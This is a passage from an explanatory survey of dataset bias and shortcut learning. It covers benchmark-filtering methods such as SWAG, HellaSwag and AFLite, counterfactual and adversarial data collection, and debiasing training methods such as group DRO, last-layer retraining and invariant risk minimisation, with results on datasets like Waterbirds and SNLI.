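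When the researchers linked only compression to the class, the networks also became better at detecting resizing, the make of the camera and the width of its aperture.

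## 2018 onward: repairing the data

Someone who knows that a feature gives away the label can delete examples until it no longer does. The 1,000 photographs of cows and camels include only 25 cows on sand and 25 camels on grass, so balancing them would mean keeping 25 from each of the four groups and deleting the other 900. *When More is Less* (2023) reports a test of this repair on medical data from pairs of hospitals. Making the disease equally common in both hospitals' data often improved performance on the worst group, but not always. Lost data explains some of the failures, because balancing helped more consistently when the researchers kept the training sets the same size.

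This kind of balancing also works only for a bias that someone has already identified. Starting in 2018, researchers tried to find the easy examples automatically.

### SWAG and HellaSwag

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, built 113,000 multiple-choice questions from video captions. One question describes a woman taking a seat at a piano on stage and asks which of four endings comes next. The right answer, that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys, is the real caption. People who write wrong answers leave artifacts, as the SNLI workers did, so a language model wrote 1,023 candidate endings for each question, and a procedure called adversarial filtering chose among them:

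1. Assign nine of the machine-written endings to each question.
2. Split the questions at random, 80% to 20%, and train a classifier on the larger part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. In the smaller part, find the endings that the classifier rejects easily, and replace two per question with endings that it finds more convincing.
4. Repeat with a new split until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

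The classifier combined four simple models based on style, such as an ending's length and word choice. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. Crowd workers then removed gibberish and endings that were as good as the real one. People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, while the best programs answered fewer than 60% correctly.

BERT soon reached 86% on SWAG. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why in *HellaSwag*. BERT still scored 74.8% when they trained and tested it on the endings alone, and 60.4% when they also shuffled the words within each ending. Random guessing would score 25%. BERT had mostly learned to recognise the writing of the language model that generated the wrong endings. The filter had removed only the traces that its own weaker classifiers could detect.

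Filtering SWAG's endings with BERT lowered BERT's accuracy only to about 75%, because the pool contained too few wrong endings that could fool it. When OpenAI's first GPT model wrote the wrong endings instead, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%. HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write wrong endings and BERT to filter them, added passages from how-to articles, and had people replace any wrong ending that seemed realistic. BERT scored 47.3% on HellaSwag, and people scored 95.6%.

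Zellers and colleagues estimated that, without better algorithms, reaching human accuracy would take a single graphics processor more than 100,000 years. A newer model reached 93% within about two years. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) list six datasets that followed this pattern after their makers had filtered out easy items, and call the pattern an arms race between datasets and models.

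HellaSwag stayed in use long after that. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, removed the question text and found that about 68% of models' predictions did not change. Ten models all chose the right ending without the text on 18% of the questions, far more than random guessing would produce. At least one of the ten was right on 75%, which is unremarkable because ten random guessers would reach 94%.

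The text still mattered a good deal. When OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, was given all four options together, it scored 86% with the question and 50% without it.

Chizhov and colleagues attribute much of the problem to badly written wrong endings. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check the questions, and it flagged grammar or spelling errors in 24% of the correct endings and 69% of the sets of wrong ones. Each set has three endings, so the rate per wrong ending is roughly 32%, much closer to the rate for correct endings. The model also flagged utterly implausible wrong endings in 85% of the questions. This is partly by design, because HellaSwag's makers wanted endings that people would find ridiculous but models would often choose.

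### Deleting the predictable examples

Adversarial filtering needs a supply of replacement answers. A later method, AFLite, deletes whole examples instead, so it works on any labelled dataset. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) first used it on questions about what a word refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too large", "it" is the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase. Workers wrote 77,000 questions in nearly identical pairs like this one, and 53,000 passed a check by other workers.

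The researchers trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on 6,000 of these questions and then discarded those 6,000. They used the trained model to turn each of the remaining 47,000 into a list of numbers, and ran this loop:

1. Pick 10,000 questions at random, train a simple linear classifier on their lists of numbers, and have it answer all the others. Do this 64 times.
2. Score each question $i$ by how often the classifiers that had not trained on it were right,

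$$\tilde p(i) = \frac{\text{correct predictions for } i}{\text{all predictions for } i}.$$

3. Delete the 500 questions with the highest scores, provided the scores are at least 0.75.
4. Start again with what is left, and stop when fewer than 500 questions qualify or fewer than 10,000 remain.

The filtering left 12,282 questions. In one of the removed questions, a monkey played with the balls and ignored the blocks because it found "them" exciting. The monkey's liking for the balls and the cheerful word "exciting" point to the same answer, and many other questions had the same pattern. No single word reveals the answer, so a list of suspicious words would have missed the pattern.

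Sakaguchi and colleagues measured the distance between RoBERTa's descriptions of questions whose answer was the first option and those whose answer was the second. AFLite cut this distance from 2.53 to 0.12, while deleting the same number of questions at random left it at 2.51. The comparison is useful, but a large drop was to be expected because AFLite had used the same descriptions to choose which questions to delete. Filtering also damaged an older safeguard, the pairing of questions. A program that always prefers the trophy gets one question right and one wrong in a complete pair. AFLite deleted one half of some pairs, which left about a third of the remaining questions without a partner, and these are probably the ones that such a program gets wrong.

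Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues applied AFLite to larger datasets in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020). They filtered SNLI three times, each time with descriptions from a different model, the oldest being a network called ESIM. Each row of the table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of models trained and tested on one version of the data.

| Version of SNLI | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, hypothesis only | People |
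|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.7 | 91.3 | 92.6 | 72.0 | 88.1 |
| Random sample, 92,000 training pairs | 86.0 | 87.6 | 88.3 | 70.4 | 88.1 |
| Filtered with ESIM | 61.5 | 74.7 | 78.9 | 53.6 | 82.3 |
| Filtered with BERT | 54.2 | 61.8 | 71.4 | 49.5 | 80.3 |
| Filtered with RoBERTa, 92,000 training pairs | 51.9 | 57.0 | 62.6 | 48.5 | 77.8 |

Having less training data explains only about four of the 30 points RoBERTa lost. The filter also removed much of the information about the label in the hypothesis, though the 48.5% accuracy from the hypothesis alone is still well above the 33% expected from guessing. Human accuracy fell ten points, so the filtered data evidently contains a larger share of examples that are hard or have doubtful labels.

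Mislabelled examples would also lower a model's score, so a lower score does not prove that a dataset has improved. Training a model on the filtered data and testing it on a different dataset gives better evidence. On HANS sentences where the unbroken-string rule fails, RoBERTa scored 28% after training on all of SNLI, 20% after training on a random third of it, and 46% after training on a filtered third. On most of the other language tests, the filtered and complete data gave similar results.

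For images, filtering did not make up for the lost data. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, a network trained on a filtered 40% of ImageNet scored 10.4%, compared with 8.5% for one trained on a random 40% and 20.6% for one trained on the whole dataset.

### A filter's bias against its own model

A filter built with one model leaves the examples that model tends to get wrong. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a test correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. If a designer deletes everything the first model gets right, the first model will score 0% on the remainder and the second will still score 80%. If the two always made the same mistakes, both would score 0%. Real models fall between these cases, so the filtered test is harder for all of them and hardest for the one used to build the filter.

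In the SNLI table, for example, BERT trailed RoBERTa by 1.3 points on the complete data, 4.2 on the set filtered with ESIM and 5.6 on the set filtered with RoBERTa, but by 9.6 on the set filtered with BERT itself. RoBERTa still came first on the set filtered with RoBERTa, and BERT came first on HellaSwag, which was filtered with BERT. But each was the strongest model in its comparison, so it could have come first even if the filtering lowered its score more than the other models' scores.

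Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this with 18 models on four datasets, filtering only the test examples. When the filter used the same underlying model as the one being tested, the tested model almost always fell several places in the ranking, and it never rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at or near the bottom.

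Filtering with a strong model also made the ranking of the other models unreliable. Most of the models had scored between 80% and 90% on MultiNLI. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45% (guessing gives 33%), so a few examples could change the order. The remaining examples were disproportionately ones whose labels people had disagreed about, so comparisons between models came to depend on the least certain labels in the dataset. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several models together, which might spread the penalty across those models but would still favour disputed examples.

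B-Clean, the procedure for cleaning image benchmarks, suffers more from this weakness because it filters the benchmarks with the same models it compares.

### Changing an example until its label changes

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, applied the idea behind VQA v2's paired pictures to text by paying people to edit it. Workers reversed the verdict of a film review while keeping it coherent and making only necessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in a remark about a scene, and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. A word that the worker leaves unchanged then occurs once in a positive review and once in a negative one, so in the combined data it does not help predict the label.

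The team collected edits of about 2,400 reviews and 2,500 SNLI pairs for $10,778. Each revised review took about five minutes. They then trained an older type of network, a Bi-LSTM, on the reviews:

| Trained on | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Revised reviews | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

The network trained on the originals did little better than guessing on the revised reviews, so it must have relied heavily on words that the editors had not changed. After training on both, models depended less on irrelevant clues such as a film's genre. Some of the gain in the last row may come from twice as many examples. The revised reviews were also easier to classify than the originals. This suggests that the editors had habits of their own, which a model trained on their work can also learn.

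BERT handled the revised reviews much better, but on sentence pairs it lost more than 30 points when the premises had been edited. Training on the combined pairs removed most of the clues to the label in the hypotheses, and a hypothesis-only model did hardly better than guessing. The design guarantees part of that result, because workers edited the premise so that the same hypothesis appeared with all three labels.

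The benefit did not reliably carry over to other data. In 2020 William Huang, Haokun Liu and Samuel Bowman reported that models trained on SNLI data with counterfactual edits generalised no better than models trained on data without them. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) suggests that the edits change too few features. Several features of a text may legitimately bear on its label, but a worker who makes the smallest possible change alters only one or two. The others then appear equally often with both labels, so a model learns to ignore them along with the spurious ones. For example, if workers reverse a review's sentiment mostly by swapping adjectives, a model may learn to ignore complaints about the plot.

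Contrast sets use edited examples for testing instead of training. In 2020 Matt Gardner and colleagues had experts make small changes to test examples from ten language datasets, usually changing the right answer. One task was to decide which word a phrase belongs to. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", "with forks" describes the eating, but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" describes the spaghetti. A program that has only learned which answer usually follows "ate" and "with" must get one of the two wrong. The researchers gave credit for a set only if the program answered every version correctly. Accuracy on the edited examples was up to 25 points lower than on the original tests.

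A year later, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, checked whether edits of this kind had removed the clues in single words. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about paragraphs, many words in the original questions predicted the answer, but almost none did in the edited ones. In the film reviews, the edited texts contained as many such words as the originals. The researchers explain the difference with a theory that edits otherwise unrelated to a word remove its link with the label only when about half of them change the label. The median share of edits that changed the label, measured for each word, was 43% in BoolQ and 100% in the film reviews, where a word that had leaned towards "positive" would therefore lean towards "negative" after editing.

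The objection is fair when a model is trained on the edited reviews alone. It applies less to Kaushik's method, which trains on both the original and edited reviews, because their opposite biases cancel.

### Edits written by language models

Making minimal edits by hand is slow, and the edits tend to look alike. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to steer film reviews towards the opposite sentiment, allowing larger changes as long as the result still resembled the original. Adding these texts to the training data improved sentiment classification on both familiar and new kinds of text. In some settings it worked better than adding edits made by people.

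*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used language models for a different kind of edit, which removes a suspected cue but keeps the label. In MultiNLI, for example, "never" is associated with contradiction. GPT-4o rewrites a sentence pair without the word, code checks that the word is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the relation between the sentences is the same. Rejected edits go back to GPT-4o with comments. If a classifier becomes less confident of "contradiction" after the edit, it was probably using the cue. By this test, BERT appeared to rely on nine of ten cues and RoBERTa on six.

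Neither check would catch phrasing that GPT-4o introduced into every edit. By default, GPT-4o also removes all the suspected cues in a sentence together, so an effect the researchers credit to one cue may partly come from another.

Few studies have directly measured the artifacts in recent machine-written counterfactuals. In SWAG, a language model wrote only the wrong answers, so its style helped reveal the label. If a model edits examples of every label in the same way, its style cannot reveal the label, though the edited text may still differ from what people write. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, argue, citing earlier studies, that adding synthetic examples that contradict a shortcut mainly changes the last layer of a network and leaves the shortcut in its internal representation of the text.

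### Examples written to fool a model

Researchers can also ask people to write new examples that a current model gets wrong, instead of filtering existing ones. The writer submits an example, sees the model's answer at once and earns a reward if the answer is wrong. Researchers collected ANLI, a 2020 dataset of sentence pairs, in three rounds. The target model was BERT in the first round and RoBERTa in the other two, and before each round the researchers retrained the target on the data collected so far. Dynabench, a platform that Douwe Kiela and colleagues described in 2021, made this process continuous by allowing a stronger model to replace one that people have learned to beat.

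The method does produce hard examples. Phang and colleagues trained their 18 models on SNLI and MultiNLI and tested them on ANLI. About half did no better than chance in the first round, and in the later rounds nearly all were at chance except the largest versions of a newer model, DeBERTa. But RoBERTa scored well below chance in the two rounds where it had been the target. Writers had collected examples it got wrong, so the test is biased against it, just as a filtered test is biased against the model used to filter it. Only two of the 18 models had served as targets, so the size of this penalty is hard to estimate.

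Examples of this kind have a mixed record as training data. Phang and colleagues cite studies in which training on them helped models on other adversarial tests but hurt performance on ordinary text from new sources. They also cite a later study in which collecting examples over many successive rounds gave better results. Writers looking for one model's weaknesses have little reason to cover the rest of the task.

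### Photographs taken to order, and datasheets

Andrei Barbu and colleagues built ObjectNet, a 2019 test set, by paying people to photograph objects in their own homes. The instructions avoided photographers' usual habits by assigning the room, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint at random, so none of the three could indicate what the object was. A chair might lie on its side on a bed. The set has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet, and no training photographs.

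Leading networks were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The drop reflects the combined effects of all three controls and the cluttered rooms, and Ali Borji found in 2020 that cropping the photographs to the object recovered part of it. In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from captioned web images, scored 72% on ObjectNet, while a network equally accurate on ImageNet scored 33%. CLIP's higher score is at least consistent with better recognition, since it had no ObjectNet training set whose quirks it could learn.

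Most datasets have no such controls, and their users may not know how the data was collected. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, a document explaining why it was created, what it contains, how it was collected and labelled, and what it is suitable for. A datasheet for the DeGrave team's first COVID-19 dataset would have stated that the positive and negative X-rays came from different sources, but it would not have mentioned the position of the patients' shoulders, because nobody had noticed it. A datasheet does not change the examples in a dataset, so it has no effect on accuracy to measure, and it helps only if a reader recognises the danger in what it describes.

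### Should any single word predict the label?

These repairs raise the question of when a dataset is clean enough. Gardner and colleagues propose a strict standard for tests of language understanding: no single word should carry any information about the label. "Amazing" usually signals a good review, but it can also appear after "not" or in a sarcastic remark, so a competent reader judges by how the words combine. Gardner and colleagues accept that using "amazing" is sensible when the goal is only to sort reviews accurately, but their standard is for testing whether a machine understands how language expresses an opinion.

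To test a word, they compare the share of its occurrences that have a given label, $\hat p$, with the share expected if the word meant nothing, $p_0$. With $n$ occurrences of the word,

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

In a dataset with three equally common labels, $p_0 = 1/3$. If a hypothetical word occurs 500 times and 36% of those occurrences are in neutral examples, $z$ is 1.3, a value that chance alone would reach or exceed about one time in ten. With 5,000 occurrences and the same percentage, $z$ is 4.0, which chance would reach or exceed about once in 30,000 times. The word's link with the label is equally strong in both cases, but it is easier to distinguish from chance in the larger dataset.

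Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI at once, so they needed a $z$ of about 5 to keep false positives rare across the whole list. The invented word would reach that $z$ at roughly 7,700 occurrences.

More data from the same writers will not weaken the link. Suppose there are two labels, and that people discard a share $r$ of the examples that pair a word with the label they find unnatural. The word then appears with the other label in a share

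$$\frac{1}{2-r}$$

of its occurrences, whatever the size of the dataset. Discarding just one in ten gives 52.6% instead of 50%. Adding writers helps where their habits differ, but not where they all share one.

SNLI contained many such words, including ordinary ones like "for", "to" and "near". To test whether models used them, the researchers gave a trained model single words instead of sentences. Its confidence in a label was, on average, 8 to 15 points higher for the 50 words most strongly linked to that label than for the 50 least linked. One-word inputs are so unnatural that this result may not reflect what the model does with whole sentences. Filtering can weaken the links. Another team had selected a subset of SNLI examples that were ambiguous for a model, and it contained far fewer of these words than a random sample of the same size.

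Schwartz and Stanovsky reply that balancing single words does not go far enough to remove every shortcut, and that going further removes the task. They give a training set of four phrases:

| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words appears once with each label, so the set meets Gardner's standard. A model can still memorise the four word pairs, and it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". To prevent this, a designer would have to balance pairs of words too, then groups of three, and so on. But a model also needs those pairs to learn what "not" does. Once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, nothing in the data predicts the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would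 remove the shortcuts and keep the meaning.

They also doubt that full balancing is desirable. People are usually happy to receive a gift, so someone who reads that Ann received one will reasonably assume she was pleased unless the text suggests otherwise. A model trained on a dataset in which gifts please and annoy people equally often would learn not to make that assumption. Much of what people communicate depends on such defaults, because speakers leave out what they expect others to know.

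This objection is stronger for training data than for tests. A model can learn the default from ordinary text and then take a test with equal numbers of welcome and unwelcome gifts, which can show whether it responds to the words that override the default. Schwartz and Stanovsky also think models should not always rely on defaults. They propose giving models more context and training them to recognise when it is insufficient, so that they can decline to answer or ask the user a question.

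## 2019 onward: changing the training so that a model ignores the bias

A developer who cannot clean a dataset, or would lose too much by cleaning it, can keep the data and change the loss that training minimises. The new loss needs information beyond the ordinary labels, because when cows and grass appear together in the photographs, the labels don't show which of the two "cow" refers to. Some methods use a description of the bias. Others need a group label for every example, or a record of its source. A few train on the ordinary labels alone, though their inventors usually needed group labels to choose the settings.

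### Training alongside a biased model

Someone who can describe a shortcut can usually build a model that takes it. Two teams published a way to use such a model within weeks of each other: He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, and Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. They first train a bias-only model, which might see only the opening words of a question about a picture, or only the hypothesis of a sentence pair. They then freeze it and multiply its probabilities by those of the main model:

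$$\hat p(y\mid x)\;\propto\; p_{\text{bias}}(y\mid x)\; p_{\text{main}}(y\mid x).$$

Training adjusts the main model so that the product of its output and the bias-only model's output fits the labels. Researchers then drop the bias-only model and use the main model alone.

Suppose a hypothesis contains "nobody", and the bias-only model gives "contradiction" a probability of 90% and the other two labels 5% each. Before training, the main model gives each label a third, so the product, rescaled to sum to 100%, is also 90%, 5% and 5%. With the usual loss, each training step raises the main model's score for the correct label in proportion to one minus that label's current probability.

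| Correct label | Push in ordinary training | Push with the bias-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction (the cue is right) | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Implied (the cue is wrong) | 0.67 | 0.95 |

The example that breaks the pattern now counts more than nine times as much as the one that follows it. He et al. show that an example has no effect on the main model when the bias-only model is certain and right, and that training proceeds as usual when the bias-only model gives every label equal probability. So if the cue gives the right label in every training example, the main model learns nothing.

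He and colleagues tried the method with BERT on HANS, where the sentences in each pair share words but one need not follow from the other. With a bias-only model built to detect shared words, the F1 score for pairs where the hypothesis does not follow rose from 0.08 to 0.71 on the broadest of the three word-matching rules. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.5% to 81.7%, and a weaker network's fell by more than 13 points.

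The method may not have worked for the stated reason. Training with a bias-only model that saw just the hypothesis, and so could not detect shared words, raised the same F1 score even further, to 0.80, though it helped less on the other two rules. BERT also trained for eight passes over the data with the new method and four without it, so longer training may explain some of the gain.

Multiplying the two models assumes that, once the label is known, the biased features say nothing about the rest of the input. Clark and colleagues planted a clue that broke this assumption. A mark elsewhere in the sentence showed when the clue was random, but the bias-only model could not see the mark. The main model learned to cancel the clue in those cases by leaning the other way, and gave the label it pointed to an average of 22.5% instead of 33%. To fix this, Clark and colleagues let the main model decide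 for each example how far to trust its partner:

$$\hat p(y\mid x)\;\propto\; p_{\text{bias}}(y\mid x)^{\,g(x)}\; p_{\text{main}}(y\mid x).$$

The main model can now absorb the bias by setting $g(x)$ to zero, so the researchers added a penalty to discourage this. On VQA-CP v2, where the common answers change between training and testing, ordinary training scored 39.2%, the plain product 39.9%, the version with $g$ 48.7% and the version with the penalty 52.1%. The last figure is optimistic, since the researchers chose the strength of the penalty on the test set, as earlier work on VQA-CP had done, because they had no other data with a changed mix of answers.

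A simpler method, giving less weight to examples that the bias-only model finds easy, sometimes works as well. In Clark and colleagues' tests of BERT on HANS, this method scored 69.2%, compared with 67.9% for the product of experts and 62.4% for ordinary training.

### Waterbirds and the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to test methods that use group labels. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto scenes from another. The 4,795 training images contain 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Researchers have tested most later methods on it.

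Their training method, group distributionally robust optimisation or group DRO, minimises the average loss of whichever group has the largest:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big).$$

For the cows and camels, a model that judges by shape does better on this objective than one that judges by background, because the background rule gets every animal in the two small groups wrong. The training procedure keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. After an example from group $g$ with loss $\ell$, it multiplies $q_g$ by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small constant, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts the network in proportion to $q_g$. Groups with high losses therefore gain influence over the training until their losses fall.

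Group DRO helps much less than expected when a large network is trained with the usual settings, because the network can memorise every training example, and then no group has a large training loss. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the network predicts hair colour, and blond men are the rare group. Worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with or without group DRO.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to stop the network from memorising the training data. On Waterbirds they penalised large weights 10,000 times as heavily as usual, and group DRO reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst group. With the same penalty, ordinary training's worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%, because a network that has to make some mistakes lowers its average loss by making them in the small groups. They then added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss because small groups generalise worse. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy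 rose to 90.5%, and its average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. After a wider search over settings, worst-group accuracy was 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ordinary training.

The search also covered a simpler method that draws examples from every group equally often. It scored 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, not far below group DRO. On MultiNLI, with groups defined by label and the presence of a negation word, it scored 64.8%, slightly worse than ordinary training (66.4%) and much worse than group DRO (77.7%).

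Group DRO can still work when the group labels are somewhat wrong. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label for each person's sex in CelebA portraits with a label for whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes. Group DRO still reached 78.9% on the original groups, compared with 86.7% when it used the exact labels.

### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO adjusts the whole network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that this is often unnecessary. They trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with the misleading backgrounds and 93.7% with the same birds on plain grey. A network trained without images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water scored 38.4% with the backgrounds and 94% without them.

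So these networks could recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight in the final decision. They had been pretrained on ImageNet, where they had presumably already learned a good deal about birds.

The last layer of such a network multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Kirichenko and colleagues keep the features, written $\phi(x)$, and discard the weights. They train new weights $w$ on a small set $B$ with equal numbers from every group,

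$$\min_w\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\ell\big(w^\top\phi(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1,$$

where the second term drives many weights to zero and so drops unhelpful features. The calculation takes minutes, even on more than a million images. The result on Waterbirds was 92.9%, slightly above group DRO.

That comparison gives the newer method an advantage. Its balanced set came from the validation images, which Sagawa and colleagues had deliberately divided evenly between land and water backgrounds. Judging by the split sizes, those images should include well over 100 waterbirds on land. Group DRO used them only to choose settings, and the training set it learned from had 56 waterbirds on land.

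Kirichenko and colleagues also revisited Shah and colleagues' paired pictures, in which networks used a handwritten digit at the top and ignored the photograph below. When the digit matched the label 99% of the time, the researchers could recover the photograph's class from the network's features almost as well as if there had been no digit. When the digit always matched, they could still recover the class of easier images, such as clothes, but less reliably for photographs of cars and trucks.

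Retraining the last layer cannot recover a feature that does not reach that layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) report in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, and that worst-group accuracy improved when a new classifier could choose features from every layer. A network may also never learn the feature. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained a network from scratch on pictures of cats and dogs with four planted shortcuts, then retrained it on pictures that varied all four. Retraining only the last layer brought worst-group accuracy to 19.0%, while retraining the whole network brought it to 71.3%.

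### The same rule in every environment

Often nobody has marked the suspect feature, but the records say which hospital or camera an example came from. Invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses such sources, called environments. It assumes that the intended feature has the same relation to the label everywhere and that spurious features do not. If $\Phi$ turns an input into features, $w$ turns features into a label, and $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, the method solves

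$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

The constraint requires one rule $w$ to be the best possible in every environment. Suppose 95% of animals appear against their usual background in one country's photographs and 80% in another's. The best weight for the background then differs between the countries, so features that include the background violate the constraint. Shape predicts the animal correctly 90% of the time in both countries, so features based on shape alone satisfy it.

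Checking the constraint exactly takes too much computation, so the practical version multiplies the network's output by a number fixed at 1 and penalises the squared slope of each environment's loss with respect to that number. In the best-known demonstration, a handwritten digit's colour predicted its label better than its shape did in training, but the link between colour and label was reversed in the test. Ordinary training scored about 17% on the test and invariant risk minimisation about 67%, while a perfect classifier based on shape alone would have scored 75%.

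In 2020 Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that even in a simple linear setting the method can need more environments than there are spurious features, and that in nonlinear settings it can fail badly on environments unlike the training ones. In 2021 Pritish Kamath and colleagues found very simple problems on which the practical version generalised worse than ordinary training. Memorisation is also a problem, because a network that fits every training example almost perfectly has a slope near zero in every environment and so satisfies the penalty whatever features it uses.

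### Learning from a first model's mistakes

Just Train Twice, from Evan Liu and colleagues in 2021, needs neither group labels nor environments to train. The researchers train a first model briefly and list the set $E$ of training examples that it gets wrong. They then train a second model from the start with extra weight on that list:

$$\min_\theta\;\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big),\qquad \lambda>1.$$

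If the first model classifies 1,000 cows and camels by the ground alone, it misclassifies the 50 that are off their usual ground. With $\lambda=19$, those 50 carry as much total weight as the other 950. The first model's training has to stop early, because with enough training it would memorise the exceptions and leave the list of mistakes empty.

The method depends on the mistakes coming mostly from the small groups, but a model can also misclassify an example because it is blurred or mislabeled. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, measured how well several difficulty scores pick out the examples that go against a bias. Two scores similar to a list of errors, based on how wrong or how unsure a model is, did substantially better than chance on all five datasets. A third counted how often a model went from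 classifying an example correctly to misclassifying it. Its average precision was well above that of a random ranking on Waterbirds (23.9% against 4.7%), but only slightly above it on another photograph collection (35.9% against 30.4%).

Dharmasiri and colleagues also found that picking hard examples could make a subset less biased without reliably making the model trained on it more robust. They discarded the rest of the data, whereas Just Train Twice keeps all of it, so their finding may not apply to that method.

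### Ordinary training, tuned properly

In 2021, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, one of the inventors of invariant risk minimisation, presented DomainBed, a test suite for comparing methods of coping with new environments. They used the same kind of network for every method and tried the same number of settings for each. They tested the methods on seven collections of images, including the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues. Averaged over the seven, no method beat ordinary training by more than about one percentage point. Earlier papers had apparently compared carefully tuned new methods with poorly tuned old ones.

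The two researchers also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, since a developer preparing a model for an unfamiliar hospital has no data from that hospital to choose them with. DomainBed is a weaker test of how methods handle a single strong shortcut, like the one in Waterbirds, because several of its datasets vary mainly in image style, such as photographs versus sketches, and because it reports average accuracy.

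Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues made a similar point about group labels in 2022, reporting that simple balancing could compete with group DRO. One way to balance the data is to cut every group to the size of the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% for this method, close to group DRO's 91.4%. On CelebA, the method leaves about 5,500 of 162,770 images and reaches 85.6%, compared with 88.9% for group DRO.

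The match is much poorer on MultiNLI, at 68.9% and 77.7%, where balancing leaves about 9,000 of 206,000 sentence pairs. A network that has already learned a lot about birds can learn to classify them using 224 pictures, but classifying sentence pairs seems to require more examples.

Kirichenko and colleagues point out that virtually all these methods, including those that train without group labels, use group-labelled examples to choose their settings. Alavi ran several of the methods with one common optimiser and no search for good settings, which gives an idea of how much this tuning matters. The table compares Alavi's worst-group accuracies, in per cent, with the published ones that Kirichenko and colleagues collected.

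| Method | Waterbirds, published | Waterbirds, untuned | CelebA, published | CelebA, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 74.1 | 46.9 | 44.8 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | – | 77.1 | – | 34.3 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 80.6 | 81.1 | 49.8 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 86.3 | 88.9 | 87.6 |
| Last layer retrained | 92.9 | 92.2 | 88.3 | 89.9 |

Just Train Twice lost nearly all its advantage on CelebA. Alavi also cut the first model's training on Waterbirds from 60 passes to one, but the original setting on CelebA was already a single pass, so the loss there probably comes from the other settings. Alavi was promoting a rival method and had little reason to make these methods perform their best. Even so, the two methods that learn from group labels directly lost far less of their advantage than Just Train Twice, which uses the labels only for tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues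 conclude that anyone who has group-labelled examples should train on them.

### When suppressing one shortcut strengthens another

In 2023 Zhiheng Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset with two planted shortcuts instead of the one in Waterbirds. The task is to tell city cars from country cars, and both the background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, usually match the label. They also found a natural shortcut in ImageNet, where many pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to other pictures made a wide range of models less accurate. Methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut often increased reliance on another, a problem the researchers compared to the game Whac-a-Mole.

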